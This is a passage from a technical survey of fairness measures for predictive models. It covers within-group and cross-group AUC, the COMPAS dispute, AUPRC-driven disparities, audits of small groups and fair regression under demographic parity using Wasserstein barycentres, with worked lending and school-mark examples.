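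The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. Baker and colleagues accept that someone who needs a model for one specific cutoff may do better with a measure taken at that cutoff, but they give two reasons to look at a range of thresholds. Many tools advise a person who makes the final decision, and populations change after a model goes into use, so a model that works only at one threshold may soon stop working there. They recommend partial AUC for such cases, alongside several other measures. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that AUC is not inherently bad as a validation metric, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Both want models judged by more than one number, and both reject a universal AUC cutoff, such as 0.7, above which any model counts as good.

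Neither group was neutral. Three of the five people who wrote the critique worked at the American Civil Liberties Union, which had publicly criticised PATTERN. Two of the five who wrote the reply had worked on large commercial projects that use predictive models in education. Most of their arguments rest on short calculations, so readers can check them without trusting either side.

Developers often reduce a fairness gap by post-processing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Baker and colleagues argue that, because the developer does not know in advance where those thresholds will fall, it makes sense to start from a base model that ranks well across a range of them. AUC or partial AUC can identify such a model. Once the thresholds are fixed, the lender still has to check each group's error rates and precision.

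## AUC compared between groups

A developer who chooses a base model by its AUC also needs to know whether the model ranks people equally well in every group. The usual check is to calculate AUC separately for each group, comparing only that group's positive cases with its own negative cases. The difference between the results is the within-group AUC gap. With more than two groups, analysts usually subtract the lowest AUC from the highest:

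$$\text{AUC gap}=\max_g \text{AUC}_g-\min_g \text{AUC}_g.$$

An AUC of 0.80 in group A and 0.72 in group B gives a gap of 0.08.

The AUC gap is popular because it needs no threshold and can compare groups with different base rates, since AUC does not depend on the share of positive cases. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) used it to audit conventional and simulated quantum classifiers. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, a condition that affected 28.5% of patients aged 40 or under and 45.6% of those over 60. Even an unbiased model would flag a larger share of the older patients and so have a demographic parity gap. The paper therefore treated demographic parity only as a supplementary measure.

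### Comparisons that within-group AUC leaves out

Suppose a lender scores eight applicants. Repayment is the positive case again, so a high score helps the applicant.

| | Repayers' scores | Defaulters' scores | Within-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 |

Within each group, the model ranks every repayer above every defaulter, so the AUC gap is zero. Yet both of group A's defaulters score higher than both of group B's repayers. If the lender has money for four loans and gives them to the highest scorers, it lends to everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

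Within-group AUC cannot detect this because it never compares people from different groups. The lender could subtract 0.1 from every score in group B, or change the scores in any other way that keeps their order, and both within-group AUCs would stay at 1.0. But applying a single threshold to everyone treats the two groups' scores as being on the same scale.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for the missing comparison, which they call xAUC. Cross-group AUC is the probability that a positive case from one group scores higher than a negative case from another. Write $\text{AUC}_{gh}$ for the probability that a random positive case from group $g$ outscores a random negative case from group $h$:

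$$\text{AUC}_{gh}=P(s_i>s_j \mid i \text{ positive in } g,\; j \text{ negative in } h).$$

When $g$ and $h$ are the same group, this is the within-group AUC. In the example, $\text{AUC}_{AB}$ is 1, because group A's repayers outscore group B's defaulters in all four pairs, and $\text{AUC}_{BA}$ is 0. The cross-group gap is the difference between them, which here is 1, the largest possible value.

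Kallus and Zhou also prove that pooled AUC, calculated over everyone together, is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group AUCs. If $p_g$ is the share of all positive cases that belong to group $g$, and $q_h$ is the share of all negative cases that belong to group $h$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_g\sum_h p_g\,q_h\,\text{AUC}_{gh}.$$

In the example, every share is one half, so each of the four terms has a weight of 0.25 and the pooled AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

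The pooled AUC can be high even when the model ranks a small group badly, because comparisons involving that group have little weight. If group B supplied only 10% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters, and the scores were distributed as before, $\text{AUC}_{BA}$ would have a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The pooled AUC would be 0.91, although every group B repayer would still rank below every group A defaulter.

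Because of the weights, pooled AUC can also change when base rates change. Suppose group B had six repayers instead of two, with scores in the same range. Group B would then supply three quarters of all repayers, the weight on $\text{AUC}_{BA}$ would rise to 0.375, and the pooled AUC would fall to 0.625, even though none of the four component AUCs had changed. Pooled AUC is unaffected by a change in the overall base rate only if each group's share of the positives and of the negatives stays the same.

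### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about equal AUCs concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. The online tutorial *Algorithmic Fairness* calculates that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

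The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the scores were fair. It argued that AUC was similar for Black and white defendants, which it called accuracy equity, and that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. The tutorial's figures are consistent with the second claim, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated high risk reoffended.

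To test what the AUC argument leaves out, Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, on the records of 6,167 people in the COMPAS data and evaluated it on held-out cases. They used this model's scores instead of the COMPAS tool's own, which run only from 1 to 10. The positive case was a person who did not reoffend within two years, so a high score meant low risk. They repeated the analysis on three other datasets.

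| Dataset and positive case | Groups | Within-group AUC | Cross-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: did not reoffend | Black / white | 0.737 / 0.701 | 0.604 / 0.813 |
| Framingham: developed heart disease | men / women | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.795 / 0.737 |
| German credit: repaid | under 25 / 25 and over | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.708 / 0.802 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Black / white | 0.923 / 0.898 | 0.865 / 0.944 |

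Each cross-group figure compares the named group's positive cases with the other group's negative cases. On the COMPAS data, the model ranked Black defendants among themselves slightly more accurately than it ranked white defendants among themselves. But when a Black person who did not reoffend was compared with a white person who did, the person who did not reoffend got the safer score only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%. This cross-group gap of 0.21 is about seven times its standard error, if the two estimates are treated as independent. The within-group gap of 0.036 is less than twice its standard error. The Framingham result is the clearest example of within-group AUCs missing a disparity, since they are equal while the cross-group AUCs differ by 0.058.

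The gap on the COMPAS data appears with RankBoost as well as logistic regression. RankBoost optimises the ranking directly, and it gave cross-group AUCs of 0.599 and 0.827. Averaging also obscures extreme cases, such as the 15 white people who reoffended but got safer scores than nearly all the Black people who did not reoffend.

These results weaken the developer's defence but do not settle the dispute. A similar AUC in each group means the tool ranks Black defendants against each other about as well as it ranks white defendants against each other. ProPublica's complaint was about what happens when courts judge both groups on one scale, which a within-group AUC does not measure. The results come from a model that Kallus and Zhou trained on the same records, so they do not measure the commercial tool's own cross-group gap.

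A cross-group gap is not proof of a faulty score either. Kallus and Zhou found that their COMPAS model was well calibrated overall and within each group. A lender's model can have the same combination of properties. Suppose it gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2:

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 repay, 15 default | 5 repay, 20 default | 65% |
| Group B | 20 repay, 5 default | 15 repay, 60 default | 35% |

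In both groups, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay, as do 20% of those with a score of 0.2, so the scores are calibrated by group. Both within-group AUCs are 0.75. But counting ties as half, a group A repayer scores higher than a group B defaulter 92% of the time, while a group B repayer scores higher than a group A defaulter only 57% of the time. This difference arises because the groups have different base rates and the model cannot identify every repayer.

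The recorded base rates of reoffending in the COMPAS data also differ, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the tutorial's figures. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap unfair when base rates differ assumes that a randomly chosen Black person who did not reoffend should face about the same risk of misranking as a randomly chosen white person who did not. Someone who cares most about calibration may reject that assumption.

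To close the gap, Kallus and Zhou also stretched the disadvantaged group's scores with an order-preserving function, which leaves both within-group AUCs unchanged. On the COMPAS data, the cross-group AUCs became 0.724 and 0.716, and the pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The pooled AUC fell by 0.019 on the German credit data and by 0.003 on the Adult data, and it hardly changed on the Framingham data. These losses were small, but a well-calibrated score would lose its calibration in the group whose scores change. A court would also have to score defendants differently by race, which the law may forbid.

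### Choosing models by AUPRC

The measure that developers use to choose a model can itself create an AUC gap. Because AUPRC gives more credit for correcting mistakes near the top of the ranking, it can favour one group over another, as McDermott and colleagues prove in a third theorem. Suppose group B has the lower base rate, $\pi_B$, and the model is perfectly calibrated for group B. Then

$$\lim_{\pi_B\to 0} P(\text{the correction that raises AUPRC most is within group A})=1.$$

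A calibrated model's average score for group B equals that group's base rate. As the base rate falls, group B's members move toward the bottom of the ranking, where improvements raise AUPRC the least. A developer who chooses models by AUPRC will therefore tend to pick those that rank group A's members better.

In 2024, McDermott and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated scores for two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they took 50 steps, each time correcting the single mistake that raised the chosen measure most. In a more realistic version, they took 25 steps, each time generating 15 random reshufflings of nearby scores and keeping the best one. They ran both versions on 20 random datasets.

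Optimising AUC raised the AUC of both groups together. Optimising AUPRC raised the AUC of the group with the 5% base rate much more, and in the reshuffling version it lowered the AUC of the other group. The simulated groups were very small. The reshuffling version used 100 people per group, so a group with a 1% base rate had about one positive case. The direction of the effect matches the theorem, but the experiment gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a real dataset.

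McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four real public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital records, with sex and race as sensitive attributes. For each pairing of dataset and attribute, they checked whether models with a higher overall AUPRC tended to have a larger AUC gap in favour of the group with the higher base rate, and whether this tendency was stronger than for overall AUC. AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate more strongly than AUC did when base rates differed more, but there was no consistent pattern when they were similar.

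Across the eight combinations, the rank correlation between the difference in base rates and the strength of this effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). This supports the theorem, although there were only eight points from four datasets, and none of the base rates differed by as much as the factor of five in the simulation. Developers have little reason to expect this problem when their groups have similar base rates, but if they are predicting a rare disease that is several times more common in one group, they should compare the AUC of each group before choosing a model by AUPRC.

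### Training models to have equal AUCs

Kallus and Zhou measured gaps in existing scores. Other researchers build such comparisons into training, usually by maximising overall AUC while limiting the differences between groups. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) uses a table with one entry for every ordered pair of groups. For yes/no outcomes, the table contains all the within-group and cross-group AUCs. A developer can require all the entries to be nearly equal, such as within 0.1 of each other, or maximise the lowest one.

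Narasimhan and colleagues recommend leaving out the cross-group entries when nobody can label such pairs reliably. Sports fans can rate sports videos well and cooks can rate cooking videos well, but few people can say whether a sports video is better than a cooking video. Lending does not have this problem, since repayment means the same thing in both groups.

Two groups can have equal AUCs but very different refusal rates at the threshold a lender uses. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows this with a bank whose defaulters have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Repayers from each group are equally likely to outscore a random defaulter, so the AUCs are equal. But repayers' scores in the first group are concentrated near 1, with a few low ones, while those in the second are spread more evenly between 0.6 and 1. At a threshold of 0.85, the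 bank refuses 30% of repayers in the first group and 60% in the second. These rates match only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also approve about a quarter of defaulters.

This happens because two ROC curves with equal areas must cross somewhere, but not necessarily near the threshold in use. Vogel and colleagues instead propose requiring the groups' score distributions to agree at several chosen points. They prove that, if the distributions are smooth enough, agreement at closely spaced points limits how far the distributions can differ between those points. A bank that lends only to applicants with high scores could therefore choose points in the upper range and leave the rest of the ranking unconstrained.

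They tested both kinds of constraint on the COMPAS and Adult income data. On the COMPAS data, equalising the AUCs removed most of the overall difference. But among the top quarter of risk scores, where a court might set its cutoff, the model still ranked Black people who did not reoffend too high slightly more often than other people who did not reoffend. Constraints at two points in that range removed this difference too, with little loss of AUC. On the Adult data, the unconstrained model often ranked men with low incomes above women with high incomes, but much less often ranked women with low incomes above men with high incomes. The AUC constraint corrected this on average but put men at a small disadvantage among the top scores. Constraints at chosen points corrected that too, but reduced AUC more noticeably.

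Later methods still use constraints on whole AUCs. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires every within-group and cross-group AUC to be close to the overall AUC, and allows for errors in the recorded group memberships. *FairPOT* (2025), a post-processing method, counts a model as fair when its cross-group gap is below a chosen tolerance. Vogel and colleagues' objection applies to both, so a lender that uses either should still check the error rates at its own threshold.

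*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) extends the same comparisons to models that predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. It reports the within-group and cross-group gaps separately because either can be large when the other is small. With several groups, it also reports the worst result across all ordered pairs.

### Audits and small groups

Many recent medical audits compute AUC within each group and report the gaps. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) evaluated a model on 62,285 cases. AUC ranged from 0.683 for Asian patients to 0.694 for Black patients, a gap of 0.011. The largest AUC gap, 0.030, was between types of insurance. Both gaps were below the audit's limit of 0.05, so its developers made no correction. They also compared the share of readmissions the model missed in each group at one common threshold,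 and the largest difference was 0.034. The AUC gap alone would not show that one group's scores were too low.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show that the AUC gap between groups can be much smaller than the gap in true or false positive rates. They simulated patients and distorted some measurements for a disadvantaged group, which can move that group's scores across a threshold without much changing their order within the group. For one model that predicted diabetes, the largest AUC gap between types of insurance was 0.10, while the largest difference in true or false positive rates was 0.55.

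Small groups cause a different problem, because an AUC gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose five groups each have 10 positive cases, 990 negative cases and a true AUC of 0.8. Each estimate then has the standard error of 0.085 calculated earlier, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2. This average gap grows as an auditor compares more groups.

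*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC gaps between groups with bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test data. A model passes only if the whole interval is below 0.05 and fails only if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. On a 2024 US health survey with a test set of 1,950 people, a model that predicted heart disease had a gap of 0.328 between racial and ethnic groups (interval 0.248 to 0.718). Two of the groups had about 14 and 26 people. At the survey's base rate of 7.5%, a group of 14 contains about one person with heart disease, so its AUC depends almost entirely on where the model ranks that person.

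Without the two smallest groups, the AUC gap was 0.221 and the model still failed. On another survey, with 820 people in the test set, the result was inconclusive, with a gap of 0.075 and an interval from 0.037 to 0.141. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their 0.05 limit as a starting value that users should adjust, so a gap just above or below it has no special meaning.

DeLong's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for AUC, gives an interval of zero width when the model ranks a group perfectly, even if the group has only two repayers and two defaulters. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing groups, therefore switches to another method for perfect rankings and for groups of 50 people or fewer. AUC can't be calculated for a group with only positive or only negative cases. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care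 data, had to leave some results blank for this reason.

Audits that examine many groups also need to allow for the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it and requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) search automatically for groups with unusual AUCs, such as women in rural areas. They test what they find on separate data, and compare each group's AUC with those of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance to see whether a low AUC is unusual for so few cases.

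An audit may find no significant gap because it has too little data. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the median group had 308 patients in the test data. Error rates differed by 0.113 on average between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. Because the smallest age group had few positive cases, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.33 or more.

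### Groups that are harder to predict

Even a precisely measured AUC gap does not necessarily mean that a model ranks one group worse than it could. Suppose a lender can use its data to split group A into halves with a 90% and a 10% chance of repaying, and group B into halves with a 70% and a 30% chance. The best possible model gives everyone their true probability, and its AUC is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B. No model that uses the same data can raise the 0.7, so the lender could close the gap only by ranking group A worse.

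The lender cannot tell from AUCs alone whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from the limits of the data. Kallus and Zhou point out that nobody can observe how far a model falls short of the best possible score, because the data record only whether each person repaid, not how likely they were to repay. Equal AUCs are just as ambiguous. If the best possible AUC is 0.9 in group B but only 0.7 in group A, a model that reaches 0.7 in both has no gap, even though it falls well short of what is possible for group B.

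Groups can also differ in how varied their members are. A group with both very safe and very risky borrowers is easier to rank than one whose members all have similar finances. If the recorded outcomes contain label bias, the AUC measures how well the model predicts those biased records. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that experts in the field have to judge whether a gap in AUC reflects a real biological difference or the effects of inequality, since the two cannot be distinguished from the AUC alone.

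The right remedy depends on the explanation. If the model has seen too few people from group B, more records of the same kind may help. If the records contain little information about group B's finances, the lender needs new information, such as rent payments. The intensive-care study tested the first remedy by adding patients from other sources to the training data. The change in a group's AUC was not significantly related to the number of patients added from that group, the group's share of the data, or the similarity of the new source to the old one.

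## Regression: reporting RMSE with fairness gaps

AUC needs a yes/no outcome, so when a model predicts a number, such as a student's final mark, analysts usually report its RMSE together with a fairness gap. Some gaps compare the groups' predictions, and others compare the errors in those predictions. A change to the model can close one kind of gap and open the other, so a paper that reports only one kind may omit some of its method's drawbacks.

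### Gaps between the groups' predictions

Suppose a school predicts final marks out of 20 for students in groups A and B. The simplest fairness gap is the mean difference, $|m_A-m_B|$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average predictions in each group. Like RMSE, it is measured in marks.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance compares the whole distributions. If $F_A(t)$ is the share of group A whose predicted mark is $t$ or lower, then

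$$\text{KS}=\max_t\,|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|.$$

KS has no units and runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. It is also the largest gap in selection rates that a single cutoff could produce.

The Wasserstein distance compares students who hold the same rank in their own groups. If $Q_A(u)$ is the predicted mark that a share $u$ of group A falls at or below, then

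$$W=\int_0^1 |Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)|\,du.$$

To estimate it from a test sample, an analyst sorts each group's predictions and lines them up by rank. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, give the rule for groups of different sizes, which is to split the ranks wherever either group moves on to its next member. If group A's predictions are 11, 13, 16 and 18, and group B's are 9 and 13, the calculation is:

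| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Second quarter | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Third quarter | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Top quarter | 18 | 13 | 5 |

Averaged over the ranks, the groups' predictions differ by 3.5 marks, so $W$ is 3.5. The difference between the group means is also 3.5, because group A is ahead at every rank. $W$ is larger than the difference in means when each group is ahead at some ranks. KS is 0.5, because half of group B and nobody in group A has a prediction of 9 or lower.

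Some papers use the type-2 Wasserstein distance, $W_2$, which squares the differences before averaging and then takes the square root. Here it is 3.67. Ye and colleagues also prove that $W$ is at most KS times the range of the predictions. If every prediction lies between 0 and 20, a KS of 0.05 means that $W$ is at most one mark.

Small samples inflate KS because it is a maximum. Even if a model satisfies demographic parity perfectly, KS will average about 0.12 on a test sample with 100 students from each group. An analyst should compare a reported KS with this chance level before treating it as evidence of a disparity.

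### Gaps between the groups' errors

The group error gap, $|\text{RMSE}_A-\text{RMSE}_B|$, requires the actual marks of the students in the test sample. Some analysts instead compare the groups' average absolute errors or their whole error distributions. RMSE is the same whether predictions are too high or too low by a given amount, so a model that marks everyone in group A two points too low and everyone in group B two points too high has a group error gap of zero. The average signed error (predicted minus actual) is different for the two groups, at −2 for group A and +2 for group B.

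### The least costly way to reach demographic parity

Enforcing demographic parity usually raises RMSE when the groups' outcomes differ. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently worked out the smallest possible increase for models that may use group membership.

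Let $f^*$ be the best possible prediction, which is the average outcome among people with the same characteristics and the same group. The squared error of any other prediction $g$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2=\mathbb{E}(Y-f^*)^2+\mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2.$$

A model's mean squared error is the sum of noise that no model can remove and the average squared distance between its predictions and the best possible ones. The most accurate fair model is therefore the one whose predictions are closest to the best ones by this distance.

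Under parity, both groups' predictions must follow the same distribution. Moving a group to that distribution changes its predictions least, in total squared difference, when its members stay in order. If two students in the group have predictions $a<b$ and the two available values are $c<d$, moving $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $d$ gives a total that is $2(b-a)(d-c)$ smaller than moving $a$ to $d$ and $b$ to $c$.

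It remains to choose the common distribution. At each rank $u$, group A's students start at $Q_A(u)$ and group B's at $Q_B(u)$, and they must all end at one value. The value with the smallest average squared move is the average of the two, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, $p_A$ and $p_B$:

$$q(u)=p_A\,Q_A(u)+p_B\,Q_B(u).$$

Mathematicians call the resulting distribution the Wasserstein barycentre. For two groups, the added squared error is

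$$p_A\,p_B\,W_2^2,$$

where $W_2$ is the type-2 distance between the groups' best predictions.

A developer can apply this to any trained model. The procedure finds a new student's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages these predictions. It needs each person's characteristics and group but no outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, whatever the data or the base model, the expected KS is at most about $6/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller group in the sample used for the adjustment. This limit is 0.06 with 10,000 people, but with 100 it is 0.6, which guarantees very little.

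The adjustment also leaves the average prediction over the whole population unchanged. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, point out that a company using it to set wages would keep the same total wage bill. They also warn that the adjustment preserves any bias within a group. If the base model ranks older women too low among women, they will still rank too low afterwards.

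### A worked example

Suppose the school's best predictions follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 14 marks in group A, an average of 10 in group B, and a standard deviation of 2 in both. The noise has a variance of 9, so the base model's RMSE is 3.

If the groups are the same size, the common distribution has a mean of 12. A student in group B with a prediction of 12 ranks above 84% of that group. The student at the same rank in group A has a prediction of 16, and after the adjustment both get 14. Every prediction moves by 2 marks, which adds 4 to the mean squared error and raises RMSE to $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.61.

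The school could also move each prediction only halfway to parity. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, formalised partial parity by limiting a model's unfairness to a chosen fraction of the base model's. Moving predictions a fraction $t$ of the way reduces the Wasserstein distance by that fraction but adds only $t^2$ of the squared error that moving them all the way would add. No other change reduces the type-2 Wasserstein distance by as much while adding less squared error.

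| Group sizes | Share of gap closed | Overall RMSE | RMSE, group A | RMSE, group B | Wasserstein distance | KS | Group error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | Half | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | All | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% A, 10% B | None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
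| 90% A, 10% B | Half | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3.50 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 90% A, 10% B | All | 3.23 | 3.03 | 4.69 | 0 | 0 | 1.66 |

Closing half the gap costs a quarter of the added squared error. With equal groups, that is 1 of the 4 units.

When group B is only 10% of the students, the overall loss of accuracy looks smaller, but most of it falls on group B. The common distribution lies close to group A's, so group A's predictions move by 0.4 marks and group B's by 3.6. The base model had no group error gap, and full parity creates one of 1.66 marks. A paper that reported only overall RMSE and KS would show full parity with a small loss of accuracy, and would omit the new error gap.

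### Errors that no model can avoid

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a lower bound on the two groups' errors that also covers models without access to group membership. If a model satisfies demographic parity, then

$$\text{RMSE}_A+\text{RMSE}_B \ge W_2(\text{outcomes in A},\ \text{outcomes in B}).$$

The proof uses the fact that a group's RMSE is at least the type-2 Wasserstein distance between its predictions and its outcomes. This holds because the RMSE matches each student's prediction to that student's own mark, while the Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square difference that any matching can achieve. Under parity, the two groups' predictions have the same distribution. By the triangle inequality, the distance from group A's outcomes to the shared predictions plus the distance from there to group B's outcomes is at least the distance between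 the two groups' outcomes.

In the school example the bound is 4 marks, so at least one group must have an RMSE of 2 or more. If the marks contained no noise, the barycentre would reach the bound exactly, with group RMSEs of 2 and 2 for equal groups, or 0.4 and 3.6 for the 90/10 split. With noise, the group RMSEs add up to 7.2 and 7.7 respectively. Zhao extends the bound to noisy data by subtracting twice the sum of the errors that no model could avoid. This gives 4 − 12 = −8, a bound that every model satisfies. The barycentre formula is more informative because it gives the exact loss of accuracy. For yes/no decisions the loss takes a different form and needs separate proofs.

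Zhao also notes that enforcing parity increases error more when the base model uses group membership, because that model is more accurate to begin with. Two papers can therefore report different increases in error for the same fair predictions if only one gave its base model access to group membership.

### Capping each group's error

Bounded group loss, the cap on each group's error that Agarwal and colleagues prefer to strict equality, means minimising the overall loss subject to

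$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,f(X)) \mid \text{group } a\big] \le \zeta_a \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, such as squared error, and $\zeta_a$ is the cap. For squared error, a cap of 16 limits the group's RMSE to 4.

Their algorithm trains an ordinary regression, then repeatedly increases the weight on any group whose error is above its cap and retrains. It combines the resulting models by picking one at random for each prediction. If no combination meets the caps, it reports that the problem has no solution. On new data, a group's error may exceed its cap by an amount that shrinks as the group's training sample grows, so the smallest group has the weakest guarantee.

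A cap can be combined with demographic parity. In the 90/10 school, the developer can place the common distribution closer to group B than the barycentre does:

| Rule for placing the common distribution | Common average mark | RMSE, group A | RMSE, group B | Overall RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight groups by size (barycentre) | 13.6 | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.23 |
| Cap each group's RMSE at 4 | 12.6 | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.37 |
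| Weight groups equally | 12.0 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

All three rows have a KS of zero. Zhao recommends the last approach, which he calls the balanced error rate, for high-stakes decisions. It closes the group error gap but makes predictions worse for 90% of students and lowers the average predicted mark from 13.6 to 12. It also leaves group A's predictions 2 marks too low on average and group B's 2 marks too high.

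### Experiments on fair regression

Agarwal and colleagues tested demographic parity in 2019, but not bounded group loss. Two of their three datasets have numeric outcomes. One contains the grade averages of 20,649 US law students, with race as the sensitive attribute, and the other contains violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether most residents are white. On the third, the Adult income data, they compared the predicted probabilities for men and women. They also ran tests on random samples of 2,000 from each of the two larger datasets.

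Their method sets a grid of 40 thresholds and requires the groups to have similar shares of predictions above each threshold. They varied how similar the shares must be to trace a trade-off frontier for each dataset. One comparison method, by Johnson and colleagues, fits a linear model whose predictions have no correlation with the sensitive attribute. Another enforces parity at a single threshold.

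Agarwal and colleagues' method reduced the disparity considerably on every dataset with little drop in accuracy, except on the crime data, where the drop was larger. It did better than the zero-correlation model on the numeric tasks. On the full Adult data, the single-threshold method was slightly better, which they attribute to shortcuts in their algorithm. They published the results as curves of loss relative to the best baseline, so readers cannot recover each model's RMSE.

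Chzhen and colleagues published a full table in 2020, covering the law school and crime data and three datasets of students' grades: a US youth survey (NLSY), 649 students at two Portuguese schools, and 5,000 students at an unnamed university. They averaged results over 30 random splits of each dataset into 70% training and 30% test data. The table below gives their results for random forests, which average many decision trees. The RMSE figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors (MSE) they reported.

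| Dataset | Random forest: RMSE / KS | With Agarwal and colleagues' method: RMSE / KS | With the barycentre: RMSE / KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.14 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.02 |
| NLSY | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| Portuguese schools | 1.89 / 0.45 | 1.97 / 0.07 | 2.04 / 0.02 |
| University | 1.14 / 0.10 | 1.18 / 0.02 | 1.22 / 0.01 |

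The barycentre method had the smallest KS and the largest RMSE on all five datasets, so neither method was better on both measures.

In the crime data, Chzhen and colleagues split the communities by the share of Black residents into groups of 970 and 1,024, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the theory, the difference in averages alone should add about 0.25 × 0.22², or 0.012, to the squared error. The random forest's MSE rose by 0.013, from 0.020 to 0.033.

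Chzhen and colleagues emphasise that their method's relative loss in accuracy is much smaller than its relative gain in fairness. With random forests, its MSE was about 12% higher and its KS 53% lower than with Agarwal and colleagues' method. These percentages are hard to compare. The 12% rise in MSE is only about 6% in RMSE, and on the university data, a fall in KS from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as a 50% improvement, though few people would notice the difference.

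The Portuguese test set has about 195 students. If it contains equal numbers of boys and girls, even a perfectly fair model should show a KS of about 0.12 by chance, far above the smallest reported value of 0.02. The reported value may be this low because the adjustment used the test students' own characteristics, which it can do because it needs no outcomes. A school should not expect a gap as small as 0.02 among new students.

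In a 2021 experiment, Zhao trained a neural network on the law school data with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal representations. Over five runs, the strongest penalty lowered the average KS from 0.30 to 0.05 and the group error gap from 0.011 to 0.006, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. A weaker penalty lowered the error to 0.030, which Zhao suggests is a side effect of limits on the network's weights. Improving parity therefore added almost no error here, but this may be because the base network had room to improve.

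### Losses other than squared error

RMSE suits a model that estimates an average, but a hospital planning for bad days may want the 75th percentile of demand, and a model of rare events may predict counts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the barycentre result to such cases in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*. They prove that, for many losses, the best fair model still depends only on a person's rank within their group. The model applies the same increasing function, $Q$, to that rank in every group, so parity holds.

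Only the choice of $Q$ depends on the loss. With squared error, $Q$ is the weighted average from the barycentre formula. With absolute error, $Q(u)$ is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcomes at rank $u$ and usually has no formula. Feng and colleagues estimate it by fitting an ordinary model for each group, converting its predictions to ranks, and then fitting a single increasing curve from ranks to outcomes, using everyone's data.

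They tested the method on the crime data, with communities in four racial categories, by predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They compared it with a 2022 method that finds the fair predictions closest to the ordinary ones in squared distance. Over 100 random splits, the new method had lower quantile loss and kept KS low. The older method solves a slightly different problem, because the fair predictions closest to the ordinary ones are not always the most accurate.

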